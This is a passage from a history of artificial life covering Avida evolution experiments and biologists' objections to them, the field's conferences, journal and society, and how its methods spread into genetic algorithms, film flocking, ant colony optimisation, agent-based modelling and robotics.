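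Survival of the flattest comes close to the kind of universal statement about life that Langton had promised. Wilke's team saw it in programs before anyone demonstrated it in a virus, but they were testing a prediction from quasi-species theory, which the chemist Manfred Eigen had begun to develop in 1971 for populations of copying molecules. Avida's contribution was to show that the prediction held in populations that evolved by themselves. Avida's users sometimes claim more, as when *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013) cites the same work as pointing to "undiscovered effects in evolutionary theory", which gives it too much credit.

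### The objections from biologists

Within weeks, the Edinburgh evolutionary geneticist Nick Barton and his colleague Willem Zuidema published the most detailed criticism of the 2003 experiment, *Evolution: The erratic path towards complexity* (2003). They called the study intriguing but thought the harmful mutations that Lenski and colleagues had emphasised were less surprising than they seemed. In a population of only 3,600, some harmful mutations will spread by chance. In organisms that reproduce without sex, others will spread because they share a genome with a good mutation.

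Barton and Zuidema also worked out roughly how often evolution should use a harmful mutation as a stepping stone. A mutation that arises at rate μ₁ and lowers fitness by a fraction *s* lasts about 1/*s* generations before selection removes it. In that time, a second mutation that makes the pair advantageous can arise at rate μ₂, so useful pairs accumulate at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/*s*, compared with μ₁ for single useful mutations.

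If the first mutation halves fitness and μ₂ is Avida's 0.0025, then μ₂/*s* is 0.005. That makes one useful pair for every 200 useful single mutations, if opportunities for the two are equally common. If the mutation rate were a million times lower, there would be one pair for every 200 million. Barton and Zuidema concluded that such pairs would rarely matter in most real organisms, with some exceptions such as folded RNA, where a change in one base is often soon followed by a change in the base it pairs with. Their estimate limits the 2003 paper's most striking result much more than its main one, because the argument for useful intermediates doesn't depend on harmful steps.

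Barton and Zuidema also thought that artificial life could be useful to population genetics. Population genetics can calculate how gene frequencies will change given the possible genotypes and their fitnesses, but it does not explain where those come from. In systems like Tierra and Avida, the fitness of a genotype results from what the program does. But they complained that much of the field was "rather isolated from traditional evolutionary biology", and that Lenski and colleagues were no exception because they had made little use of existing theory. Lenski is one of the best-known experimenters in evolutionary biology, but the complaint is fair to the paper, which reports what happened in 23 populations and does not predict how long EQU should take to evolve. The team had followed Miller's rules to pick a known problem, work with a biologist and run proper controls, but not his rule to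 start from an existing model.

Other biologists objected to the method itself. Francisco Ayala, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, told O'Neill, "Computers can give you only what you put in." In a natural model such as a bacterium, he said, the researcher puts nothing in and only isolates a small part of reality. Ray recalled an eminent British biologist who dismissed digital evolution by saying, "It's just not biology. Period. End of discussion."

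Taken literally, Ayala's objection is too strong. Lenski's team supplied an ancestor, 26 instructions and a list of rewards, but no way of performing EQU, and the populations found many. But Ayala is right that someone chose the instructions and the rewards, and a different choice might have led to a different result. Adami wrote that changing the instruction set can markedly change the course of evolution. In his experiments with bacteria, by contrast, Lenski chooses what sugar to feed them but not how their genes work.

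Lenski replied to O'Neill that Avida is both an instance of evolution and a model of it. He also said that comparing programs with bacteria was a "win–win situation", because agreement suggests a general rule and disagreement leads researchers to look for the cause. The second reply is more persuasive, and it matches what happened with survival of the flattest. Lenski also concedes with it that biologists can learn little about bacteria from a digital result until somebody compares the two.

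Adami gave a more philosophical defence in his ecosystems paper, where he imagined two ways to study a wave with a computer. A programmer can solve the equation for a wave, and nobody would think there was a wave in the machine. Or the programmer can make neighbouring memory cells interact like masses on springs, and then a real disturbance travels through the memory. He argued that Avida is like the second case, so its users are doing experiments, not simulations. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* (Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria, 2019) likewise calls Avida studies "true experiments". Even if they are, an experiment on one kind of organism still has to be relevant to another kind, and Ayala's doubts were about relevance.

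Paul Rainey, an evolutionary ecologist who studies bacteria and is a friend of Lenski's, made the most specific criticism. In his test tubes, genotypes interact with each other and with an environment that they keep changing, and he told O'Neill that Avida captured none of this. Adami replied that his group was already adding several kinds of resource to Avida, so that populations could split into species. Better software can address this kind of criticism, and the later work on parasites partly did.

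### The BEACON centre and what came after it

Funders accepted the method more readily than some biologists did. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported the 2003 paper, and Adami's team received the first money that the National Institutes of Health gave to digital life research. In February 2010, as The State News reported in *MSU awarded $25M grant to establish new science center* (2010), Michigan State beat hundreds of other universities to an NSF grant for a centre called BEACON, the Bio/computational Evolution in Action Consortium. BEACON had four partner universities.

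NSF's *Studying Evolution in Action* gives the terms as $25 million over five years, with one possible renewal. NSF later renewed the funding with another $22.5 million. Erik Goodman, the director, said the laboratory and digital work were meant to support each other. Biologists who could not explain a laboratory result could look for an explanation in digital organisms, then test it in the laboratory.

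Much of BEACON's work did not involve Avida. The zoologist Kay Holekamp planned robotic hyenas that would interact with real ones, and engineers used simulated evolution to design car parts. This breadth probably helped win the grant, but it also means the $47.5 million does not show how much NSF was willing to pay for digital organisms.

The centre's public record is sparser after the second grant. In July 2024, the list of annual reports on BEACON's website ran from 2010 to 2021, and NSF's *Bio/computational Evolution in Action CONsortium (BEACON)* page is now labelled "Archived". The software has outlasted the grants. According to ISAL, the second version of Avida is still the most actively used, and Ofria is working on a fifth. Avida-ED, a browser-based teaching version, lets high-school and college students run their own evolution experiments.

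Avida also has users beyond Michigan. Ortega, Wulff and Fortuna, at a research institute in Seville, built a standard vocabulary for Avida research and linked it to a database of more than a million digital organisms (*Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform*, 2023). They did so partly because unclear terms make "some biologists feel reluctant" to take up the method. Unclear terms can explain only part of that reluctance, since neither Ayala nor Rainey had complained about vocabulary.

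Papers from 2025 and 2026 refer to Avida more often than they use it. Stepney gives it as an example of a system that researchers start with handwritten replicators. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) cites it as earlier work, as does *Digital Red Queen* (2026), in which language models evolve programs that fight each other. Lenski and others had re-run evolution from earlier points in both bacteria and digital organisms. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026) applies this technique to evolutionary computation, the engineering field that solves problems by mutating and selecting candidate solutions. Researchers are still developing digital evolution methods on other platforms. *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution* (2025) is about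 reconstructing family trees from digital evolution experiments on very large computer chips.

### What biologists accepted

Biologists accepted Avida as a legitimate way to study evolution, but few adopted it for their own work. Canino-Koning and colleagues counted "hundreds of studies", and the review *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) compares Avida with models of RNA and proteins and finds that they share important properties. But *Evolved digital ecosystems*, written by Avida users, puts the word "experimental" in quotation marks because "not everyone is satisfied" that the results carry over to living species. Gregori and colleagues are more typical. They took an idea that digital organisms had made prominent and studied it in samples from patients, without running digital organisms themselves.

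Artificial life as a field gained less from this than Avida did. Adami's early papers on the system have "Artificial Life" in their titles, but the phrase does not appear in NSF's account of BEACON or in the main text of the 2003 Nature paper, which is about "digital organisms". Ortega and colleagues call their field "digital evolution". Lenski did not need Langton's larger claims to justify his experiments, and a biologist could accept every result in the 2003 paper without deciding whether the programs were alive.

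## The journal, the conferences and the society

By 2003, when Lenski's team published the EQU experiment, artificial life had its own conferences, a journal and a professional society. It still has all three, but almost everyone who runs them holds a post in another subject.

### Two conference series that became one

Langton organised the first three workshops, and the Santa Fe Institute hosted the second and third, in February 1990 and June 1992. In July 1994 the workshop moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Langton gave the opening talk. It was the first one he had attended as a participant rather than an organiser.

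By then, European researchers had started their own series. The European Conference on Artificial Life (ECAL) first met in Paris in December 1991, and from then on it met in odd years and the older series in even years. The older series also went to Nara, Sydney, Winchester and Odense, according to a list of meetings by the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL), although *The International Conference on Artificial Life*, an ISAL encyclopedia entry, calls it "US-based" from 1991 on. The two series merged after the fourteenth ECAL, in Lyon in 2017, and held their first joint conference in Tokyo in July 2018. The field had already met every year since 1990, so the merger mainly replaced two names and two sets of organisers with one of each.

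The conference usually lasts five days and mixes papers with workshops, tutorials and art. The 2024 meeting in Copenhagen had fourteen workshops, eight tutorials and the tenth Virtual Creatures Competition. In the preface to the *Proceedings of The Artificial Life Conference 2024* (2024), Andrés Faíña, Sebastian Risi and their co-editors wrote that academics were under pressure to show direct paths to impact, and that they would instead dedicate the meeting to "the weird and wacky of ALife". The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave one of the keynotes in Sapporo in 2023. That meeting also included a workshop on what artificial life could contribute to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values people intend, according to the *Preface* to ALIFE 2023 (2023).

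Nobody seems to have published year-by-year attendance figures. Yaeger put the 1990 workshop at about 340 scientists. The organisers of ALIFE 2025 in Kyoto expected "more than 400" researchers when they invited companies to exhibit. Some meetings in between were smaller. ISAL's encyclopedia gives a range from a hundred to several hundred, and Hiroki Sayama, who presented at the 1998 meeting in Los Angeles, remembers it as "much smaller than what it is now" in Čejková (2026), *What is ALife?*. Attendance probably fell after the first excitement and later recovered to a little above its 1990 level.

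In 2023 the artificial life conference received 243 papers and abstracts and accepted 99 as talks and 43 as posters. In 2024 it received 210 and accepted 103 as talks and 24 as posters. The nearest comparison is GECCO, the main conference in evolutionary computation, which is itself a fairly specialised part of computer science. The *Proceedings of the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference* lists 462 submissions to GECCO in 2017, of which 178 were accepted. SIGEVO's *List of Accepted Posters* for 2026 lists 158 posters, more than the talks and posters combined at either of these artificial life conferences.

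Researchers who need publications for a job also look at rankings. The conference has a rank of C in ICORE, a ranking of computing conferences, according to the publication page for *Transformational Novelty with an Automata Meta-Chemistry* (Adams, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the 2026 conference. C is the lowest of ICORE's four main grades. This would matter more to a young computer scientist than to a biologist or a philosopher, and most of the organisers of recent meetings have been in computing.

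### The journal *Artificial Life*

MIT Press published the first issue of *Artificial Life* in the winter of 1993/94, with Langton as founding editor. The first three issues contained only overview articles by members of the editorial board. Dave Cliff, a computer scientist at Sussex, reviewed them for Times Higher Education. He admired the articles and thought Langton and the 39 other people on the journal's boards included most of the field's influential researchers.

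Cliff was less sure about what would come next. He suspected that the scope of the journal, and of the field, was "so wide as to verge on the nebulous". Theoretical biologists increasingly accepted computer experiments, and several established journals accepted papers on engineering inspired by biology. MIT Press itself already published two more clearly focused journals, *Adaptive Behavior* and *Evolutionary Computation*. He asked why anyone would send a paper to *Artificial Life* instead. Miller similarly told his colleagues to publish in biology journals. Lenski's group published its two best-known Avida papers in *Nature*.

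The journal has survived, but it is small. It publishes about 17 articles a year, according to LetPub, a company that sells editing services to authors. The usual measure of a journal's standing is its impact factor, the average number of citations that its articles from the previous two years receive in a given year. The impact factor of *Artificial Life* was 1.042 in 2015, according to SPECIES, a European society for evolutionary computation, and fell to 0.667 by 2020. The *Journal Information* page on MyHuiban, a site that tracks journals and conferences, listed it at 1.6 in August 2024, and the site's latest figure is 1.5.

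The apparent fall and recovery reflect very few citations. With 17 articles a year, the impact factor is based on about 34 articles, so going from 0.667 to 1.5 takes only about 28 more citations, which a single popular article could receive.

The gap in impact factor between *Artificial Life* and larger journals is more reliable than the trend. In the 2024 table, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* had an impact factor of 5.1, more than three times that of *Artificial Life*. *Life*, a general life sciences journal, has an advertised impact factor of 3.4. LetPub ranks *Artificial Life* 159th of 210 journals in artificial intelligence.

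The journal does better over a longer period. Exaly, a site that aggregates citation data, lists 718 papers with about 16,900 citations, or roughly 24 per paper. The citations come from some 2,300 journals, an average of only about seven per journal. Researchers in many subjects have found something useful in *Artificial Life*, but probably few of those subjects have relied on it.

### Langton leaves

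In 1996 Langton was still editing the journal and directing the artificial life programme at the Santa Fe Institute. He had also been the driving force behind Swarm, software developed there for simulating large numbers of interacting agents. In 1997 he founded the Swarm Corporation with Glen Ropella and Douglas Orr to sell modelling to businesses and government agencies. According to the company's description of itself, preserved on C2 Wiki's *Swarm Corp* page, he had been one of five resident faculty members at the institute for the previous four years.

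Langton did not drop the field at once. In September 1999 he took part in a debate at ECAL in Lausanne on whether artificial life was a discipline or only a set of methods. *Artificial Life: Discipline or Method?* (2000), a report on the debate by its organisers, Jason Noble, Seth Bullock and Ezequiel Di Paolo, gives his affiliation as the Swarm Corporation. He argued that the field had its own subject, the study of synthesis, on much the same grounds as in 1987. When the audience asked how to recognise good work, he proposed checking whether a model makes predictions that others can test in the real world. For example, simulations of species evolving together had produced many small extinctions and a few large ones, in a regular proportion known as a power law, which suggested looking for the same law in natural extinctions.

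Lancaster (1999) reported in the project's newsletter, *Swarm SFI-Hive Pheromone, October 1999*, that the Santa Fe Institute was handing the Swarm software over to a new non-profit organisation, along with the copyright and a few donated computers, and would phase out its funding and technical support. The new organisation hoped to hire five full-time staff with help from Swarm's users, and Langton sat on its first board.

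After that he gave up artificial life, and he has published no research since. He does not seem to have explained publicly why. The field lost its best-known advocate, but its institutions depended on him less than the press profiles of the early 1990s suggested. The conferences continued every year. Mark Bedau, according to his MIT Press author note, became the journal's editor-in-chief. In 2021 Alan Dorin of Monash University and Susan Stepney of the University of York took over, as they announced in *News from the New Co-Editors in Chief* (2021).

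Langton's departure came at about the time public interest was levelling off. In *The past, present, and future of artificial life*, a 2014 review, Wendy Aguilar and colleagues describe a search by Sayama for how often the phrase "artificial life" appeared in print. Its use rose sharply from 1986, peaked in 1997 and then settled. An even higher peak came around 1821, three years after Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein*.

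### The society

Artificial life researchers had been meeting for almost fourteen years before the field had a legal body. ISAL's founders incorporated it in May 2001 as a non-profit in Oregon, where Bedau taught at Reed College. The *Articles of Incorporation of International Society for Artificial Life* list its purposes as promoting research and education and sponsoring conferences.

ISAL's members elect most of its board. In September 2025, the society announced twelve candidates for six seats and invited bids to host the 2028 and 2029 conferences (ISAL, 2025). Choosing hosts is probably its most important job, because otherwise the series would depend on someone volunteering each year. The society also gives awards, supports a group for students and postdocs, and links the journal to the conference. Under the 2026 *Call for Papers*, any paper the journal accepted automatically received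 a talk.

ISAL's vision is for the field to be "widely known and valued", and its values include making artificial life a field in which junior researchers can have a career. A workshop at the Kyoto conference was about whether artificial life had a "marketing problem". Its organisers wrote in *Societal Outreach Initiatives for Artificial Life* that after four decades the field's impact was still largely confined to academic circles. In 1995, Cowan and Mitchell had complained of the opposite problem.

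### Where the researchers work

A few university groups have kept the field going. At Sussex, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey worked on robots whose controllers evolve, and they edited the proceedings of the 1997 ECAL in nearby Brighton. Miller and Cliff were also at Sussex, as was Maynard Smith, the field's best-known critic. Michigan State has Avida and hosted the 2012 conference. Emily Dolson, who works there, co-authored prize-winning papers in 2025 and 2026, both on organisms that live inside a host.

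Takashi Ikegami is the central figure in Tokyo. Hiroyuki Iizuka and Keisuke Suzuki both earned doctorates at the University of Tokyo and went on to Hokkaido University, where they ran the Sapporo conference. Japan has hosted four conferences in person, in Nara, Tokyo, Sapporo and Kyoto. Other groups are at York, at the University of Southern Denmark, where Steen Rasmussen works on chemical systems, and at the IT University of Copenhagen. By Exaly's count, the journal's most frequent authors are Adami with 15 papers, Ikegami with 14 and Rasmussen with 13.

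No university seems to have set up a department of artificial life. The Sapporo organisers included a linguist, a philosopher of science, a cognitive scientist and a specialist in complex systems, and the Copenhagen organisers were mostly computer scientists and roboticists. Some laboratories, such as those at Graz and Trieste, have "artificial life" in their names, but they belong to departments of other subjects.

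There is no standard degree either. Suzuki's biography in the 2023 proceedings describes his Tokyo doctorate as "in Artificial Life", but this may refer to his thesis topic, since Iizuka's doctorate from the same university is in "Multidisciplinary Sciences". As late as May 2026, ISAL (2026) was holding an online workshop for teachers to agree on what students of the subject should learn, which most established subjects settled in their textbooks long ago.

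No major funder seems to run a grant programme dedicated to artificial life. NSF funded BEACON, but as a centre for the study of evolution. The conferences raise money one year at a time. The Carlsberg Foundation (2024) gave 74,000 Danish kroner, about $11,000, for the Copenhagen conference, and the other sponsors were Google and the host university. The Sapporo organisers thanked a colleague for finding sponsors, without whom they said they could not have held such a conference.

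Some of the field's leading members did not want it to become a discipline. In the Lausanne debate, Harvey said that artificial life was not a discipline, "nor should it be". He valued the "flaky speculations and hot air" that come from crossing between subjects, and expected other sciences to take decades to accept the field's methods. He pointed out that Conrad Waddington's workshops on theoretical biology in the late 1960s had covered much the same topics, and that biologists had been slow to accept those too. He thought the best way to speed up acceptance was to work directly with biologists.

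Others in the audience suggested that the field could develop and test tools for people in other subjects to use, as statisticians do. But universities have statistics departments because thousands of students in other subjects have to learn statistics, and artificial life has never had that kind of demand for its teaching.

A field without academic posts of its own loses many of the people it attracts. Dennis Görlich, a contributor to Čejková's collection, attended the 2009 ECAL in Budapest, one of his first conferences abroad. He found it "lively and intriguing" but never went to another ECAL, and he now works in medical statistics. He thinks the experience still affects how he does research.

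### Kyoto, Waterloo and Prague

The Kyoto conference ran from 6 to 10 October 2025. Olaf Witkowski, director of the research organisation Cross Labs, chaired it, and the AI company Sakana AI was a sponsor. The listed speakers included Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, David Ha of Sakana AI and the biologist Michael Levin (ALIFE 2025, 2025). Two of the three came from AI companies, which would have been surprising ten years earlier.

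The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 21 August at two universities in Waterloo, Canada. It was held jointly with a conference on applied mathematics, and people registered for either could attend both (ALIFE 2026, 2026). The editors dedicated the proceedings, announced in Complexity Digest's *ALIFE 2026* (2026), to Harvey, who had died that year. At the closing ceremony Jitka Čejková invited everyone to Prague, where two technical universities are organising ALIFE 2027 for 19 to 23 July.

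Smaller meetings have developed alongside the main conference. The ALICE Workshop (Artificial Life, Intelligence, Complexity and Evolution) takes applicants for a week of joint projects rather than paper presentations. The next one runs from 31 January to 5 February 2027 in Geilo, Norway. An older series, the International Workshop on Artificial Life and Evolutionary Computation (WIVACE), held its twentieth edition in Cambridge in September 2026. The 2026 workshop had two submission tracks, one on deep learning and AI for complex systems and the other on modelling complex systems.

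## Where the software, robot and chemistry branches went

Artificial life had almost no academic posts of its own, so many of its methods ended up in the departments where its researchers worked. This is an example of absorption, in which other fields take over a field's methods or people, usually under other names. Some of the methods had belonged to other fields from the start.

### Genetic algorithms

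In a 2003 review, Bedau judged artificial life a success by its practical uses, mainly because of genetic algorithms. But genetic algorithms are older than the field. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) recount in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that several computer scientists tried using evolution to solve engineering problems in the 1950s and 1960s. John Holland first described the genetic algorithm in the 1960s, developed it further with students and colleagues at the University of Michigan, and published the standard book on it in 1975, twelve years before the Los Alamos workshop.

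The algorithm has four steps. Suppose a courier can carry 10 kg and has five parcels to choose from, with these weights and fees: A (2 kg, £3), B (3 kg, £5), C (4 kg, £5), D (5 kg, £9) and E (6 kg, £8). Five digits can describe any load, with a 1 for each parcel taken, so 11100 means A, B and C.

1. Start with random candidates, here 11100, 00110, 10001 and 00011.
2. Score them. The first three earn £13, £14 and £11. The last weighs 11 kg, which is too heavy, so it earns nothing.
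3. Make a new population. Throw out the worse half, which leaves 11100 and 00110. Cut both after the second digit and swap the ends, which gives 11110 and 00100. Then change an occasional digit at random. Here the third digit of 11110 flips, and the result is 11010.
4. Go back to step 2 with the two parents and the two offspring.

The four loads now earn £13, £14, £17 and £5, and the average has risen from £9.50 to £12.25. The load 11010 (A, B and D) is the best possible. The mutation was lucky, since 11110 would have weighed 14 kg. With a longer list of parcels, the algorithm would need many generations and might never find the best load.

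The courier's fees fix the fitness of every string in advance, as in most engineering uses. Mitchell and Forrest contrast this with artificial life models in which fitness depends on what happens to a creature during its life. In a model by David Ackley and Michael Littman, creatures move around a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and those that eat enough and avoid predators leave offspring. Each creature inherits one neural network that judges how good its situation is and another that chooses its moves. The judging network stays fixed for life, while the other learns from its judgements. Ackley and Littman found that populations that could both learn and evolve lasted longest before dying out, followed closely by those that could only learn. Those that could only evolve died out much sooner.

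Biologists could use this kind of model to study how learning and evolution affect each other. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had already done so with a simpler model, to test Baldwin's idea that learning helps evolution. Their creatures had 20 connections, and only one of the roughly one million possible settings was useful, so partly correct settings gave no advantage. Hinton and Nowlan then let genes leave some connections open and gave each creature 1,000 random guesses at them. Creatures that guessed correctly sooner had more offspring. Evolution eventually produced creatures born with every connection correct, which it never did without the guessing.

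Engineers usually know what they are looking for, so they prefer to specify the fitness themselves. They applied genetic algorithms with a specified fitness to circuit design and factory schedules, among other things. By 1993 they were using the name evolutionary computation for genetic algorithms and two related methods that other groups had developed separately. The field is now part of computer science and has its own journals and conferences, including GECCO. Most of its researchers had never worked in artificial life.

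### Flocks, from animation to film

Craig Reynolds published his flocking program in July 1987 at SIGGRAPH, the main computer graphics conference, two months before the Los Alamos workshop. *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (Reynolds, 1987) presents it as a way to save animators work, since drawing a separate path for each bird is tedious and the birds would probably collide. Reynolds gave each bird three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby birds, match their speed and direction, and stay close to them. He told the visual effects magazine befores & afters (*A history of CG bird flocking*, 2022) that he worked out the rules partly by watching blackbirds in a cemetery next to his office.

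The program first reached cinemas in 1992, when it animated the swarms of bats in *Batman Returns*. Andy Kopra, who had worked with Reynolds, ran the swarms at the effects company VIFX and soon found them hard to control. If a shot needed bats to keep flying past the camera, they might wander off and never return. Kopra put an invisible box in front of the camera and moved any bat that left it to the opposite side, flying at the same speed in the same direction. He called this "bat teleportation". Reynolds had already written that the charm of not knowing what a flock will do "starts to wear thin as deadlines approach". Film-makers wanted the natural look of unscripted behaviour, but they overrode that behaviour whenever it got in the way.

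Film and game studios now pay for this kind of work. Reynolds received the film Academy's Scientific and Engineering Award in 1998 and extended his rules to crowds and to characters in video games. Computer graphics used the name artificial life for a while. Owen's teaching page, *Artificial Life in Computer Graphics*, collects videos from a SIGGRAPH course called "Artificial Life", along with the wildebeest stampede from *The Lion King*.

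Reynolds admitted that it was hard to measure how valid his simulation was, but pointed out that people recognised a flock when they saw one. That was enough for the studios, which had no reason to ask whether real birds follow the three rules. Biologists took up that question and began telephoning Reynolds soon after SIGGRAPH, according to Evans in *The Hidden Bird Algorithm*. Ichiro Aoki, a Japanese researcher, had independently written a similar program to study how fish form schools.

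### Ants that plan routes

Ant colony optimisation began at the first European artificial life conference, in Paris in 1991, where Colorni, Dorigo and Maniezzo of the Politecnico di Milano presented *Distributed Optimization by Ant Colonies*. Ants find short paths to food by laying scented trails and tending to follow the stronger ones. An ant on a shorter path gets back sooner, so the scent there builds up faster and attracts more ants.

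The three engineers applied this to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every town once. An artificial ant in town *i* chooses its next town *j*, among those it has not yet visited, with a probability proportional to

τᵢⱼ^α × (1/dᵢⱼ)^β

where τᵢⱼ is the strength of the trail on the road between them, dᵢⱼ is the length of the road, and α and β set how much each counts. With α = 1 and β = 5, which worked well, an ant is 32 times as likely to take a road as one twice as long with an equally strong trail, because 2⁵ = 32. In the best version, ants lay their trails only after a complete tour. Each ant spreads an amount inversely proportional to the length of its tour along every road it used, and 30 per cent of the old trail evaporates.

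On a standard problem with 30 towns, the ants found a tour of length 420, one unit shorter than the best published tour. On problems with 50 and 75 towns, they never found the best known tour in the time allowed. On a small problem with ten towns, two simpler versions hardly used their trails, so their success there came from preferring nearby towns, which a program can do without simulating ants.

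Marco Dorigo built a career on the method at the Université Libre de Bruxelles. In an undated CV, he reports more than nine million euros in research funding since 2000, of which more than five million went to his own laboratory and the rest to its partners. Researchers now call the wider field swarm intelligence, and many of them publish in engineering journals. Dorigo's other CV lists the most cited paper that the journal *Artificial Life* has ever published, with over 1,900 citations. That would be about one in nine of the journal's citations as counted by Exaly, though the two figures probably come from different databases. This success had little to do with the founding question of what ants can teach people about life, since engineers judge a route by its length.

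### Swarm and agent-based modelling

Langton himself helped move software out of the field. He conceived Swarm, a toolkit for simulating interacting agents, as a way to explore artificial life. In February 1996 Business Week called it "artificial-life simulation software" and reported that researchers were using it to study why a Native American culture had collapsed in the twelfth century, according to a summary posted by Belding (1996), *Swarm in Business Week*. Four months later the abstract of *The Swarm Simulation System* (Minar, Burkhart and colleagues, 1996), which Langton co-wrote, described Swarm as a platform for simulating "complex adaptive systems" and didn't mention artificial life.

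The new description was accurate. Complex systems research, the study of how interacting parts produce behaviour that no single part has, covers markets and cities as well as organisms. By 2006, when Samuelson and Macal wrote *Agent-Based Simulation Comes of Age*, people had used Swarm in economics, geography, defence and industry, but newer toolkits were already replacing it. The University of Chicago created one of them, Repast, and Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, expanded it. Samuelson and Macal credit "substantial public research and development investments" for the free software. Swarm's last stable release dates from April 2009.

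Social scientists had also borrowed directly from artificial life. In August 1992 Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, sent the president of the Santa Fe Institute a memo titled "Artificial Social Life". He proposed extending the field's methods to whole societies, as he recalls in *Inverse Generative Social Science* (Epstein 2023). With Robert Axtell he then built Sugarscape, a simulated landscape where agents with different eyesight and metabolism gather sugar, trade and grow rich or starve. Tyson's *Artificial Societies*, published in MIT Technology Review in 1997, called the pair "Brookings Alife developers".

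Axtell now calls this work agent-based modelling, the usual name in the social sciences. Ecologists call it individual-based modelling, and computer scientists call it multi-agent systems. In 2025 Axtell and Doyne Farmer, the physicist who had summed up the Los Alamos workshop, published a 90-page review, *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, in the Journal of Economic Literature. They report that such models have helped to explain why turbulent days on financial markets come in clusters and how one bank's trouble spreads to others.

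Epstein also addressed Jack Cowan's complaint that Santa Fe researchers mistook resemblance for explanation. Epstein's motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it", but he explicitly denies that growing a pattern is enough to explain it. A simulation might produce the right pattern in an absurd way, so a match only makes its rules a candidate explanation, and choosing between candidates takes data about real people.

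Agent-based modeling has succeeded more in some subjects than in others. According to *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026), researchers in public health, criminology and sociology now accept it, though earlier critics dismissed its "toy models". Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, write that social scientists have always considered it unorthodox. They add that management scientists were also keen to import "the edge of chaos", the idea whose experimental support Mitchell and colleagues had removed. *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics* (2022), a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, blames "thought leaders" who did too little science, and points out that economists already had plenty of formal models. The title is too strong, since economists do publish agent-based models,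 but even Axtell and Farmer still describe the method as "emerging" in economics, some thirty years after Sugarscape.

### Brooks's robots and the vacuum cleaner

In the early 1980s a typical research robot built an internal map of its surroundings and planned a route before it moved, often very slowly. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed building the controller in layers instead. The bottom layer only keeps the robot from hitting things. A layer above it makes the robot wander, and another makes it head for places it can see in the distance. Every layer connects sensors to motors and runs all the time. A higher layer can override the signals of a lower one, but if the higher layer fails, the robot still avoids obstacles. In 1989 Brooks described a six-legged robot that walked this way. Bedau explains the approach as leaving as much of the behaviour as possible to the physical environment.

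Brooks did call this artificial life. He edited the proceedings of the fourth artificial life conference with Pattie Maes, and the book *The Artificial Life Route to Artificial Intelligence* with Luc Steels. But his customers didn't need the term. iRobot, which he founded with two colleagues in 1990, sold bomb-disposal robots to the US military and began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. Early Roombas cleaned a floor without a map by switching between simple behaviours, such as following a wall and moving in a spiral.

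Householders and armies thus paid for the first stage of Brooks's programme, the insect-like machines. Buyers of vacuum cleaners were not paying for its larger aim, which was to progress from those machines to human intelligence. In *Artificial life: sustainable self-replicating systems*, Gershenson and Čejková (2021) give the vacuum cleaner's inability to learn to paint as an example of what robots lack. Brooks came to think that something more basic was missing. According to Bedau, he had concluded by 2001 that the future of both artificial intelligence and artificial life depended on closing the gap between non-living and living matter.

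### Robots that evolve

Brooks and his students designed their layers by hand, but other researchers hoped to evolve designs instead. Karl Sims, an artist and engineer at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, evolved the bodies and controllers of creatures made of jointed blocks together in a simulated physical world. In one version he selected them for swimming, moving over land or following a target. In *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition*, which Sims (1994) presented at the fourth artificial life conference, pairs of creatures competed for a cube. Some reached out and pulled it in, and some blocked or pushed away their rivals. Since the rivals were also evolving, a strategy that won in one generation could fail in the next.

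Sims published the work as both artificial life and computer graphics. In 1996 he founded GenArts, a company that sold special-effects software to film and television producers. Research on the creatures stayed in universities, and the artificial life conference still holds a contest for newer ones.

Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack of Brandeis University tried to build such creatures as physical robots. In a 2000 Nature paper whose title included the phrase "robotic lifeforms", they reported evolving simulated machines made of bars, motors and artificial neurons, which they scored by how far they crawled. A 3D printer then made the bodies of the best ones in plastic, and a person only had to fit the motors. Bedau noted that this was possible because evolution could use only designs that an ordinary printer could make. The machines crawled on a real floor, though some covered less ground than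 they had in simulation.

A computer evolved the designs for Lipson and Pollack's machines, a printer made the plastic parts, and people supplied the rest. The machines did not reproduce. More than twenty years later, the Scientific American article *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create 'Artificial Life' Evolve, Too?* still ranked robots as the branch furthest from a second origin of life, because no robot could assemble itself without help from people or other machines.

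Evolutionary robotics remained a mainly academic subject. Researchers usually evolve a controller in simulation and then load it into a robot, which works badly if the simulation leaves out something important, such as friction or sensor noise. Biologists have found other uses for small robots that don't require regarding them as alive. Gershenson and Čejková cite an experiment, published in Science in 2007, in which cockroaches accepted robots into their groups and the robots changed which shelter the group chose.

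The robot branch had its greatest influence on cognitive science. Randall Beer evolved a simple simulated agent that caught falling circles and avoided falling diamonds, then worked out mathematically how it told them apart. The agent scanned each object by moving from side to side, and its decision developed from this movement and the activity of its small neural network together. No single part of the network did the recognising. Philosophers and psychologists who thought that minds depend on bodies, an approach they call embodied cognition, could now point to a working example that had no internal picture of a circle. They adopted the ideas about minds from the robot work but did not take up the question of whether a robot could be alive.

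### Protocells and droplets

The chemists had the most direct route to making life, since nobody could object that their products were only symbols, but they also had the hardest task. In 2003 Bedau described a top-down approach, which starts with a simple bacterium and replaces or removes its genes, and a bottom-up approach, which starts with lifeless chemicals and adds the properties of a cell one at a time. Steen Rasmussen, who in 1987 had expected quick success, was working bottom-up with PNA, a synthetic relative of DNA with a simpler backbone.

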